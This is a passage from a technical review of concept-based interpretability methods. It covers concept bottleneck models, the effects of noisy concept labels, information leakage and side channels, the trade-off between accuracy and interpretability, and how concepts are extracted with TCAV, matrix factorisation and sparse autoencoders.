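In another test, Feng and colleagues generated artificial outcomes from five facts in real clinical notes, such as whether the patient smoked. With 400 notes, the search predicted the outcomes as well as a model given the five correct questions. But the data were not enough to determine which version of the smoking question was correct, so the search kept several.

The method also helped a hospital data team that was predicting which heart failure patients would return. The team's existing model used laboratory results and other tabular data. It had an AUC of 0.60, meaning a 60% chance of giving a higher risk to a patient who returns than to one who does not. Adding four concepts from clinical notes raised the AUC to 0.64, with an uncertainty range of 0.58 to 0.70. Four clinicians rated the new concepts' relevance at 2.5 out of 3 on average, while no other method's concepts scored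 above 2.1.

### Choosing a concept and finding it in the data

Knab and colleagues separate choosing the concepts from grounding them. These two tasks can come in either order. The label-free method chooses the concepts first and then grounds them. Other methods do the reverse, such as *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which finds recurring patterns in a network's representations and then has language models name them.

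Choosing concepts goes wrong when the list includes ones that no photograph can show, such as "loud music", which Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, found among the concepts of the label-free method. It also goes wrong when the list leaves out something the task needs. A language model given only class names has no information about how the classes differ in a particular collection of images. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that using the target images to select concepts improved accuracy even when the candidate concepts stayed the same.

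Grounding goes wrong when a sensible concept gets the wrong score for an image. The 2023 ImageNet model gave a picture of a strainer a high score for "a hat" and classified it as a poke bonnet, which is a kind of hat. When Oikarinen and colleagues set the hat score to zero, the model's answer changed to "strainer". Improving the list of concepts would not have fixed this, because "a hat" is a good concept for other images.

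*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from vision-language models with labels from experts and concluded that the models were not yet an accurate substitute. Depending on the dataset, the models' poorer labels also led to more leakage and to concepts that were harder to separate. Vision-language models have improved, but *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) still found that relying on them can lower concept accuracy. It proposes asking experts for a few labels and using the vision-language model's representation to extend them to other examples.

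Srivastava and colleagues use an object detector instead of CLIP. The detector has to draw a box around each concept in the image, and concepts that never get a box are removed from the list. On the bird photographs, the detector found 97% of the concepts that were present, but about 28% of those it reported were absent. Some labels also reflect what the language model wrote instead of what is in the picture, because the detector searches each training image only for concepts that the language model listed for that image's class. If "yellow feet" is missing from a species' list, every photograph of that species is labeled as lacking yellow feet, even if they are visible.

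### What wrong labels do to a model

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured the effect of wrong concept labels by flipping a random share of the labels before training. They used the bird photographs and a set of animal photographs.

| | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species accuracy | 74.3% | 50.4% | 4.0% |
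| Bird concept accuracy | 96.5% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| Bird species accuracy after correcting every concept | 99.8% | 95.7% | 53.1% |
| Animal species accuracy | 86.5% | 82.3% | 41.9% |

The average concept accuracy obscures how much of the damage fell on about 23% of the bird concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on these vulnerable concepts fell to 39.6%, worse than chance, while accuracy on the others stayed at 98.6%. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the prediction were all vulnerable ones.

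Park and colleagues suggest that wrong labels harm rare concepts most. Suppose 5% of photographs show a red crown. If 20% of all labels flip, 4% of the photographs keep a correct "yes" and 19% gain a false one, so only about one "yes" in six is right. The last row for the birds shows that wrong labels also harm f. It learned from poor concept scores, so even perfect corrections afterwards cannot restore its accuracy.

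Two remedies helped with moderate noise. The first is a training method that favours solutions whose error changes little when the weights change slightly. With 20% of labels flipped, it raised accuracy on birds from 50.4% to 54.2%. The second, correcting the ten most uncertain concepts for each bird, then raised accuracy to 85.1%, compared with 65.6% for correcting ten random concepts. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy reached only 12.4% even with both remedies.

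These results don't directly predict the effects of labels from AI models, which Park and colleagues leave to future work. They flipped labels independently of the image, whereas a vision-language model may make the same mistake on every picture of a certain kind. If the model consistently scores birds' blue breasts as grey, a classifier can still use that score to identify species, so its accuracy may stay high even though the label "grey breast" is wrong.

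### Random words that predict almost as well

Accuracy can be misleading in a more basic way, because a classifier can be accurate even when its phrases don't describe the classes. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, replaced GPT-3's descriptions of birds with phrases of one to five words drawn at random from the English vocabulary. CLIP scored every photograph against every phrase, and a simple classifier predicted the species from the scores. With 512 phrases, the random words did as well as the descriptions. Their accuracy fell only slightly when the number of phrases was halved, but dropped sharply with 64. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) found a similar effect when CLIP matches images to descriptions without further training, although in that case the text still includes the class name.

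This happens because the scores can preserve everything CLIP recorded about an image, whatever the phrases mean. Suppose CLIP represents an image by two numbers, 3 and 1, and two unrelated phrases have the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1). The image's scores are then 4 and 2. Half their sum is 3 and half their difference is 1, which recovers the original numbers. The bird experiment used as many phrases as there were numbers in the image representation. Yan and colleagues suggest that random phrases have nearly perpendicular embeddings, so together they preserve almost all the information.

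Srivastava and colleagues proved a version of this for a concept layer with random weights. Let d be the length of the image representation, k the number of random concepts, w the weights of any linear classifier that uses the representation directly, and λ the largest variance of the representation in any direction. The average squared error in reproducing that classifier's output from the random concepts is at most

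λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

When d is 512, using 64 random concepts lowers this bound by an eighth, using 256 halves it, and using 512 brings it to zero. A bottleneck model with many concepts can therefore be accurate even if the names of its concepts are unrelated to its decisions.

Srivastava and colleagues respond by limiting how many concepts each class may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts, is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the last layer. They set it to five and compared their model with the label-free method and a layer of random weights. In the table, "CLIP" and "standard" refer to the image network each model is built on. The standard network for birds had already been trained to recognise the bird species.

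| Concept layer | Birds, CLIP | Birds, standard | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 25.4% | 68.9% | 18.0% | 41.5% |
| Label-free method | 31.4% | 53.5% | 52.9% | 60.3% |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% | 59.7% | 73.2% |

With the limit, random weights score well below VLG-CBM in three of the four comparisons. The exception is the standard network for birds, where random weights reach 68.9% and beat the label-free method by 15 points. This is probably because the network already separates the species so well that random mixtures of its activations identify many of them. A low limit therefore makes the test stricter, but the comparison still has to include the random layer.

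The limit also makes explanations more accurate. Researchers often explain a decision by listing its five most important concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free model's predictions changed, as did 81% and 98% of the predictions of two other models without a limit. For VLG-CBM, which has the limit, 0.12% changed.

Another way to keep a model small is to limit the total number of concepts rather than the number per class. Yan and colleagues chose 32 descriptions from a large pool and used them for all 200 bird species, with an accuracy of 60.3%. Because every species draws on all the descriptions, a limit of five per species leaves their method only five in total, and its accuracy falls to 3.6%. Five concepts per species make each decision quicker to check than 32 shared ones do, but the whole model may then contain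 hundreds of concepts for people to verify.

Swapping the names of two neurons would leave every prediction unchanged, so neither limit tests whether the names are right. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the names separately by showing crowdworkers the ten images that most strongly activated each of the 4,505 neurons in their ImageNet model. The workers agreed that the neuron's name matched the images in 76.4% of the ratings, compared with 65.2% for automatically named neurons in the original network.

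### How new the concepts can be

Every concept in these models begins as a phrase that a language model can write, so the methods mostly select from what people can already express. The selection can still be informative, because a familiar concept may be new to a particular prediction. The hospital's data team had not considered some of the features that the search proposed, including whether a follow-up appointment had been scheduled, which the hospital could change.

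Language also allows new combinations, because a short question can pick out a group of patients or objects that has no name, and the number of possible questions is unlimited. But a question is kept only if a model can answer it reliably enough for the answers to help. The label-free method is more restrictive, because its filters remove long phrases, concepts that CLIP does not detect in the training images, and concepts that the classifier's representation cannot express. An unfamiliar concept is especially likely to fail these tests, even if it would be useful.

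The language model's list of concepts may omit some distinctions. Among the ImageNet model's errors, Oikarinen and colleagues found cases where no available concept separated the correct class from the predicted one, such as two species of spider. They note that telling some snakes apart may depend on fine patterns that are hard to put into words. One response is HybridCBM, a model by Xie and colleagues that combines a fixed list with concepts learned during training, which have no names at first. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, it reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for the label-free method. The learned concepts can capture distinctions that the language model did not propose, but someone still has to work out what they mean.

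## Missing concepts, lost accuracy and information leakage

A network that forms its own concepts can keep anything in the input that helps with the task, while a model restricted to named concepts can use only what those concepts cover. If the list of concepts leaves out something useful, the model either loses accuracy or passes the missing information to its prediction in a way that people cannot interpret.

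### How much a list of concepts leaves out

A set of concepts is complete if, once their values are known, the input has nothing further to add about the answer. Information theory measures the gap. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about the answer Y in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains when the concepts C are known. The conditional information

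I(Y; X | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X, C)

is the further drop in uncertainty when the input X becomes known too. Espinosa Zarlenga treats a set of concepts as complete when this quantity is close to zero.

The two species in the earlier example differ only in leg colour, which is not on the list. If they are equally common, the listed concepts leave one bit of uncertainty about which of the two a bird is. The photograph removes that uncertainty, so the gap is one bit. If the input determines the concepts, I(Y;X|C) is also exactly how much the bottleneck raises the lowest achievable average task loss, from H(Y|X) when a model predicts from the input to H(Y|C) when it predicts from the concepts.

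A complete list of concepts does not guarantee an accurate model. The majority vote made the 112 bird concepts complete, but the bottleneck models of 2020 were still less accurate than an ordinary network because g scored some concepts wrongly.

Espinosa Zarlenga trained bottleneck models on the birds with different numbers of concepts to see how missing concepts affect accuracy. Accuracy fell most with training schemes that keep extra information out of the concept scores, such as independent training, in which f learns from the recorded concept values. The independent model identified 47.6% of the birds when it had 22 concepts, from 7 groups chosen at random out of 28. Accuracy also depends on which concepts remain. Chen and colleagues had reached 71.8% with 32 concepts chosen for the information they shared with the answer.

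Models with more freedom in how they set their scores lost less accuracy. All the models had the same named concepts, so the difference must come from other information in the scores.

### Reading the species from the decimals

Suppose two species both have black wings and no other concept on the list separates them. A jointly trained model scores "black wings" at 0.70 for photographs of the first species and 0.79 for photographs of the second. A person would take both scores to mean that the wings are black, but the function f can use the difference between the scores to tell the species apart. It might multiply the score by 100 and subtract 74.5, which gives −4.5 for the first species and +4.5 for the second. The logistic function turns these into a 1% and a 99% chance of the second species. The model identifies both the wing colour and the species correctly, but it does not use the actual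 colour of the wings to choose between the species.

This is leakage, and it can make the model give a wrong answer even when a person corrects it accurately. If a person sets the score to 1 to confirm that a bird of the first species has black wings, the sum becomes 25.5, and the model is almost certain that the bird belongs to the second species.

Mutual information gives an exact definition. I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B) is the amount by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. If the two species are equally common, the true value of "black wings" carries 0 bits about which one a bird is, because both have them, while the score carries 1 bit. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, separate two kinds of leakage. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i and Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it:

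- Leakage about the task: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)
- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

The comparison with the true values is necessary because real concepts are often correlated. For example, a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, is correlated with its stage, which describes how far the cancer has spread. A grade score may therefore contain some information about stage, but it leaks if it contains more than the true grade does. A doctor who reads a leaking score as a grade would be misled, because grade and stage have separate clinical definitions and doctors use both to plan treatment.

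Leakage between concepts can begin with how g finds a concept. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers covered the part of each image that contained a concept. The models still predicted concepts that were completely hidden, so they must have been using other parts of the image.

### Measuring leakage

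Concept accuracy does not reveal leakage, since scores of 0.70 and 0.79 both count as correct when the concept is present. Parisini and colleagues show this on a small artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the answer is yes if at least one concept is present. They compared a model that passes only ones and zeros to f with a jointly trained model that passes probabilities. The two had almost the same concept accuracy, but the jointly trained model's scores for the first concept also varied with the answer and with the other concept. When the researchers cut the weight on the concept loss to a hundredth, the scores for the first concept resembled the distribution of the answer more than that of the concept.

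Two proposed scores measure leakage. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the answer than its true value does, averaged over the concepts. Interconcept leakage (ICL) compares pairs of concepts in the same way: it takes the information that the two predictions share, subtracts the information that the two true values share, and averages the result over all pairs. Both are zero if the predictions carry no information beyond the concepts' true values. An earlier measure required training a separate small network for every ordered pair of concepts. Its results varied widely from run to run, and it gave fairly high values even for models that could not leak.

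Parisini and colleagues checked the scores against how models behave when someone corrects every concept. They took the accuracy of an f trained on the true concept values and subtracted the accuracy of the model's own f on the same values. If the first is 90% and the second is 70%, the model has lost 20 points because its f learned to use inputs that differ from the true concepts. CTL and ICL strongly predicted how models differed in their response to corrections, and leakage about the task usually did more harm. In an ordinary bottleneck model, corrections that make the answers worse are a sure sign of leakage, but there can also be leakage when corrections help.

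A model can also get a low leakage score without using its concepts to predict the answer. Skirzyński and colleagues computed the scores for four designs, with one training run each. CTL was 0.052 for a standard bottleneck model, 0.098 for a model with a vector per concept and 0.108 for one that treats concepts as probability distributions. The fourth design scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

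*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by giving each training image another image's concept labels and retraining the model. The shuffled labels keep their usual patterns but carry no information about the picture or the answer, so a model that still predicts well must be getting its information from somewhere else. In this test and a companion test, the label-free method of 2023 leaked strongly, because its f picks up the class from the continuous concept scores. This fits the earlier finding that scores for random words can identify bird species.

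### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues identify four main causes of leakage, including the following three. One is an incomplete list of concepts, because the model can improve its predictions by encoding the missing information in the concept scores. Another is too little weight on the concept loss, so encoding that information adds little to the total loss. A third is a representation with more capacity than the concept needs. A yes-or-no concept takes one bit, while a decimal number can hold many bits and a list of 16 numbers can hold even more.

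The fourth cause is an f of the wrong form, which can produce leakage even when the list of concepts is complete. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) gives a small example in which the answer is yes if exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts fully determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them with a threshold can compute it. If the sum is above the threshold when either concept is present alone, and below it when neither is, then it is also above the threshold when both are present. An f restricted to a weighted sum can therefore fit the answers only if it receives extra information, such as a number that means "the first concept without the second". Choosing a simple f so that people can read it can thus encourage leakage.

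### Yes-or-no concepts

The most direct remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In the black-wings example, 0.70 and 0.79 both become 1, so the difference between the species disappears. Parisini and colleagues describe such models as free of leakage by definition, provided that g also learns the concepts without regard to the task. Rounding alone would not be enough, because a g trained together with f could still encode the species by wrongly scoring "black wings" as absent for one of them, although this would show up as an error in the concepts.

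Rounding removes the leak, but it also discards the model's uncertainty, since 0.51 and 0.99 become the same value. The model then can't compensate for missing concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga gave his independent model as an example of a design with minimal leakage. Its accuracy was 47.6% with 22 concepts, which shows how much accuracy such a design can lose.

### A vector for each concept

A concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes the other way and gives each concept more room. For each concept and each input, the network produces two lists of numbers, one meant to represent the concept as present (ĉ⁺) and the other as absent (ĉ⁻). It also computes a probability p that the concept is present, and passes f the mixture

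p ĉ⁺ + (1 − p) ĉ⁻

Suppose that for one photograph the "present" vector for black wings is (2, 1), the "absent" vector is (−1, 0), and p is 0.7. The mixture is (1.1, 0.7). If a person confirms that the wings are black, p becomes 1 and f receives (2, 1). During training, the program corrects concepts at random, for example a quarter of them, so that f learns to respond to corrections.

The vectors depend on the photograph. For a bird of another species, the "present" vector for black wings might be (2, −1). The first number stands for black wings in both cases, while f can use the second to identify the species. A correction selects the whole vector, including the second number, so the leaked information survives. This is why these models can respond well to corrections even though they leak. Parisini and colleagues conclude that for embedding models, unlike ordinary bottleneck models, good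 performance under correction does not measure interpretability.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Parisini and colleagues reported heavy leakage in embedding models whatever the training settings, and said this cast serious doubt on whether the models were interpretable. The milder 2026 version treats leakage about the task as part of the design, but also finds leakage between concepts. A person can still read p, the probability of each concept, but the model gets from there to its answer through vectors that nobody has labelled.

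### Side channels

If information missing from the concepts will reach f anyway, it may be better to pass it separately. In a hybrid model, f receives the concept scores plus a list of unnamed numbers z that the network computes from the input. This side channel can carry leg colour, for example, so that the score for "black wings" no longer has to. The language model Steerling-8B also has an unnamed, residual part beside its concepts. The drawback is that nothing limits how heavily f relies on z. In an extreme case, z contains the answer and the named concepts have no effect on the output.

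Debot and Marra measure this reliance by replacing the side channel's values, z, with values that do not depend on the input, for example by averaging over the side-channel values of the training examples. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs for which the answer stays the same. They also count embedding models as side-channel models, because the vectors contain whatever information the network took from the input.

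Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient (adding the digits in two pictures) and even when f was flexible enough to do the addition from the concepts alone. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from computing its answer in a way people can't read when a readable way would work as well.

They then added a penalty for any difference between the predictions with and without the side channel. On the digits, models with a flexible f kept their high accuracy and stopped using the side channel. On photographs of celebrities, they compared two models that use a simple weighted sum to judge whether a person is young. The penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and it shifted many of the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as gray hair. It also made models respond more to corrections.

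On the digit task, a model that used a weighted sum was accurate with the side channel but ignored the readable route. Without the side channel, it was very inaccurate. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish the information that goes into a prediction from the function that combines it, since people might want to read either. People can read the information in a neural network that uses only named concepts, and they can read the function in a weighted sum over unnamed numbers. When a task needs more than a weighted sum, simplifying the function makes the model depend more on information that nobody can read.

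### A defence of some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga groups the objections to leakage into three: it makes the effects of corrections unpredictable, it means the named concepts only partly explain a prediction, and it may carry shortcuts that fail on new data. He accepts the third but considers it a problem of neural networks in general. He answers the first two by arguing that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. Lists from language models do not solve this, since the models built on them tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He concludes that a model without leakage is bound to be inaccurate, and that people who need accurate answers will not use it.

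He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Each concept's representation has a part that a correction overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that it leaves unchanged, Rᵢ. R is all the residual parts together, and the subscript −i means every concept except i.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual parts contain everything about the answer that the named concepts miss.
- Localization: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that a correction overwrites, with no second copy elsewhere.

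The information leaked through the decimals of the "black wings" value fails the first condition, because correcting the value removes it. A side channel that carries leg colour and nothing about wings would meet both conditions.

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds one term to the usual loss:

L = L_CBM + λ_int · E[ L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y ) ]

Here L_CBM is the ordinary loss of a concept bottleneck model, and g(x | C := c) is the representation after someone sets every concept to its true value. The new term is the average task loss after these corrections. If f is flexible enough and the corrections leave R intact, the term's minimum is H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C). The data determine H(Y|C), so the only way to lower the term is to put more of the missing information into R, which is the sufficiency condition.

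Nothing in the term enforces localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localization occurs because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the corrected values directly is simpler than storing a second copy of them. He tested this on an ordinary network with no concept loss. During training, he overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values and penalised wrong answers the network gave with those values in place. The neurons' own values came to predict the concepts fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81 (chance is 0.5).

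The main test used the birds with 22 concepts and a hybrid model with 500 unnamed numbers. With the new term, the hybrid model identified 73.3% of the birds before any correction, compared with 47.6% for the independent model. Corrections raised the hybrid model's accuracy further. It also predicted the concepts almost as well as the independent model, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. Without the term, corrections had little effect on large hybrid models when the list was limited to 22 concepts, but they did have an effect when all 112 were available.

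Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which concepts the models relied on, taking the five with the largest weights in f for each species. On average, the hybrid and independent models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, and a hybrid model trained without the new term shared 2.01 with the independent model.

These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are weaker evidence about explanations. The five largest weights can match while 500 smaller ones together determine the answer, and the comparison does not measure their total effect. The hybrid model's lead of almost 26 points came from information that the independent model could not get from the 22 concepts, so for many photographs those concepts cannot be the whole reason for the answer. Responding well to corrections does not show that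 the concepts fully explain the answer either. Debot and Marra point out that a model can use its concepts heavily, and so respond to corrections, while much of its information about the task is in the side channel.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage explains its predictions only in part. The second point confuses explaining the model's answer with explaining the correct answer. If f sees only the true meaning of the concepts, they fully account for the model's answer, however bad it is, but they cannot account for the correct one. Leakage therefore hurts someone who wants to know why a model reached a decision, even if it helps someone who wants to identify birds.

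### When people correct only a few concepts

The new term rewards good answers after every concept has been corrected, but people seldom correct more than a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, address this in a follow-up, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that localization and near-perfect sufficiency do not guarantee that corrections help. For any error rate p below one half, they construct a case in which g gets a concept wrong with probability p, localization holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short only by the entropy of an event with probability p, which is about 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Correcting the concept can nevertheless increase the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount.

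The problem arises because z stays fixed during a correction. In training, f receives certain combinations of concept scores, including their typical errors, and side-channel values, and learns to use them together. Correcting a score without changing z can create a combination that rarely or never occurred in training. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are.

Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. In models trained with Espinosa Zarlenga's term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly lowered the average loss. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before any correction. The largest increase was small, at 0.0054 on average, about a quarter of the increase that full correction caused in models trained without the term. These are averages over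 many photographs, so the harm to a single prediction could be larger.

Their remedy penalises every step that makes things worse. If S is the set of concepts already corrected, i is the next one, and ℓ is the task loss, the penalty is

L_mono = E[ max(0, ℓ(S ∪ {i}) − ℓ(S)) ]

Training uses randomly sampled sets of corrections and next concepts to correct, because 50 concepts have about 10^15 possible sets of corrections. The penalty adjusts f and the side channel but not the concept scores, so the model cannot reduce the penalty by distorting those scores. With both terms, the share of orders with a harmful state fell to 51.4% and the worst increase fell to 0.0004, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was greater when the set of concepts left out more of what the task needed. Espinosa Zarlenga recommends leakage for incomplete lists of concepts, so this harm is a drawback of his proposal,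 although training can reduce it.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, a 2025 paper that Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote, reports that when inputs differ from the training data, leading concept-based models do not improve properly after people correct their concepts. A correction fixes the named concept, but the leaked information still comes from an input that the network may have misread. People are especially likely to make corrections on such inputs, which the tests on ordinary bird photographs do not cover.

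### Whether accuracy has to suffer

The 2022 paper on concept embedding models has the phrase "Beyond the accuracy-explainability trade-off" in its title, which assumes that such a trade-off exists. Parisini and colleagues made the same assumption in 2025 but argued that the models had not escaped the trade-off and simply favoured accuracy.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejected that assumption in 2019, arguing that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. And on many problems, according to Rudin, the opaque model is no more accurate, so there is nothing to justify using it. For example, a few short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted whether a defendant would be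 arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts used. Readable models can even be more accurate, because people who understand a model notice errors in the data and fix them.

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age and number of previous offences. Each column is already a named concept, so I(Y;X|C) is zero. Accuracy then depends on whether a simple f can combine the columns well enough, and on many tables it can. For photographs, whose individual pixels have no such meaning, Rudin pointed to networks that compare parts of an image with parts of training images and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. These networks show people examples of a distinction, but people have to work out what the examples have in common.

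The results of the concept bottleneck experiments are consistent with this. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee X-rays, whose concepts radiologists use for grading. On the added digits, a flexible f reached high accuracy from the concepts alone. With 22 random bird concepts, the model without leakage was almost 26 points less accurate than the hybrid one. Accuracy suffers when the list omits something the task needs, when g cannot recognise the concepts reliably, or when f is too simple to combine them. A better list, better labels or a more flexible f can each remove part of the loss. If the missing distinction has no name yet, someone first has to find it, most likely inside a network that already uses it.

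## Extracting concepts a network has formed by itself

A distinction that a network has learned without labels exists only as a pattern in its activations. Researchers have three main ways to find such patterns. They can fit a direction to examples of a concept they already have in mind, break activations into a few parts, or train a second network to rewrite each activation using a large dictionary of directions.

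### Fitting a direction to examples

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from a concept that a person chooses. For example, to test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records one layer's activations for all of them. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. The concept vector v is perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary and points to the striped side.

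The next step measures how much the zebra score s depends on the direction v. For each zebra photograph, the researcher calculates ∇s(h) · v, the rate at which s changes as the activation h moves along v. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient ∇s(h) for one photograph is (2, 1), the result is 2.0, so more "stripes" would raise s. If the gradient is (1, −2), the result is −1.0, so more stripes would lower s. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive result. A meaningless direction also gets a TCAV score, so researchers repeat the procedure with random pictures in place of the striped ones and check that the real concept's score is different.

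TCAV can only test concepts that people supply. The direction it finds for a concept also depends on the examples, and Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2024) warn in *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* that it can mix several concepts. For instance, if most of the striped pictures show animals, the direction may partly stand for "animal". According to *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghorbani and colleagues developed ACE to remove the need for predefined concepts. ACE groups pieces of images that have similar activations, and a person then looks at each group to see what its members share.

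### Breaking activations into parts

ACE and many later methods solve versions of one problem. Stack the activations of n images into a table A, with one row per image. The aim is to find a table C of k concept vectors and a table U of weights, showing how much of each concept each image contains, such that

A ≈ U Cᵀ

The methods differ in what they allow in the two tables, as Schrodi and colleagues set out:

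- Clustering with k-means assigns each image to exactly one concept.
- Principal component analysis requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers in both tables.
- Sparse autoencoders allow only a few nonzero weights per image, and a small network computes them.

CRAFT, Fel and colleagues' method for image classifiers, uses non-negative factorisation. Suppose a layer with three neurons has the activation (2, 1, 3) for a patch of a photograph, and the factorisation has found the parts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The patch is two units of the first part plus one unit of the second. If patches with a lot of the first part show wheels and patches with a lot of the second show yellow paint, a person can read the activation as "mostly wheel, some yellow". With negative weights, the same activation could be a large amount of one part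 minus a large amount of another, which is hard to relate to anything visible in the picture.

Schrodi and colleagues erased pieces of images to check that parts found this way respond to the right things. When they removed the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, the activation's similarity to the "saw blade" vector fell sharply. After they removed an ostrich's head and neck, the vectors for the head and neck were no longer among the five most similar to the activation.

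*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove two limitations of CRAFT. CRAFT finds separate concepts for each class, so it cannot show that a network uses the same wheel concept for buses and cars. The network also does not compute its answer from the extracted concepts, so researchers can only estimate how much each one contributed.

### Sparse autoencoders

A factorisation with a few dozen parts cannot represent all the concepts in a language model. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains that sparse autoencoders are based on the idea that a large collection of texts covers a huge number of concepts, but any one sentence contains only a few. A sparse autoencoder therefore has far more directions than the layer has neurons, often 16 to 64 times as many, and uses only a handful of them to represent each activation.

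It has two steps. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths z by multiplying h by learned weights, adding a learned constant to each result and setting negative values to zero. A decoder then multiplies each strength zⱼ by that feature's direction dⱼ and adds up the results to get a reconstruction ĥ, usually with a constant term as well. Training adjusts both steps to minimise

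L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

For example, take the activation (1.3, 1.6) and a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), leaving out the constant term. Strengths of 1.3 and 1.6 on the first two directions reproduce the activation exactly, with a penalty of 2.9λ. A strength of 2 on the third direction alone gives (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 2λ. If λ is 0.1, the totals are 0.29 and 0.21, so the single feature has the lower loss. The exact reconstruction has the lower loss only if λ is below about 0.011. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the K strongest features, setting the rest to zero.

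To interpret a feature, researchers look at the inputs that activate it most. They usually have a language model write the description, since there are too many features to label by hand. In early work on a small language model, researchers found features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When it strengthened that feature, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in every reply.

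Barez and colleagues list several recurring faults. Some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some split one concept or absorb part of another. Training again from a different random starting point can also produce different features.

### Predicting from discovered concepts

Extracted concepts can replace the predefined list of concepts in a concept bottleneck model. Schrodi and colleagues used non-negative factorisation to find 3,000 concept vectors in a network trained on ImageNet. For each new image, they measure the similarity between the activation and every concept vector, subtract each concept's learned threshold, and set negative results to zero. With a threshold of 0.25, a concept with a similarity of 0.30 gets a score of 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.20 gets a score of zero. A weighted sum of the scores gives the answer.

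| | ImageNet | Birds | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the original network | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.7% |
| Accuracy of the label-free method | 78.1% | 74.4% | 50.7% |
| Accuracy with discovered concepts | 79.0% | 74.6% | 50.9% |
| Concepts used per image, label-free method | 4,238 of 4,521 | 212 of 212 | 1,820 of 2,008 |
| Concepts used per image, discovered | 21 of 3,000 | 81 of 200 | 51 of 1,825 |

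Discovered concepts are only slightly more accurate than the label-free method, whose concepts come from a language model, but they leave a person much less to read. On ImageNet, about 21 discovered concepts account for each decision, compared with more than 4,000 for the label-free method. Without the thresholds, accuracy rises to 79.6%, but nearly all 3,000 discovered concepts contribute to each decision. The discovered concepts also have no names, so a reader has to work out from example images that concept 1985, for instance, is a saw blade.

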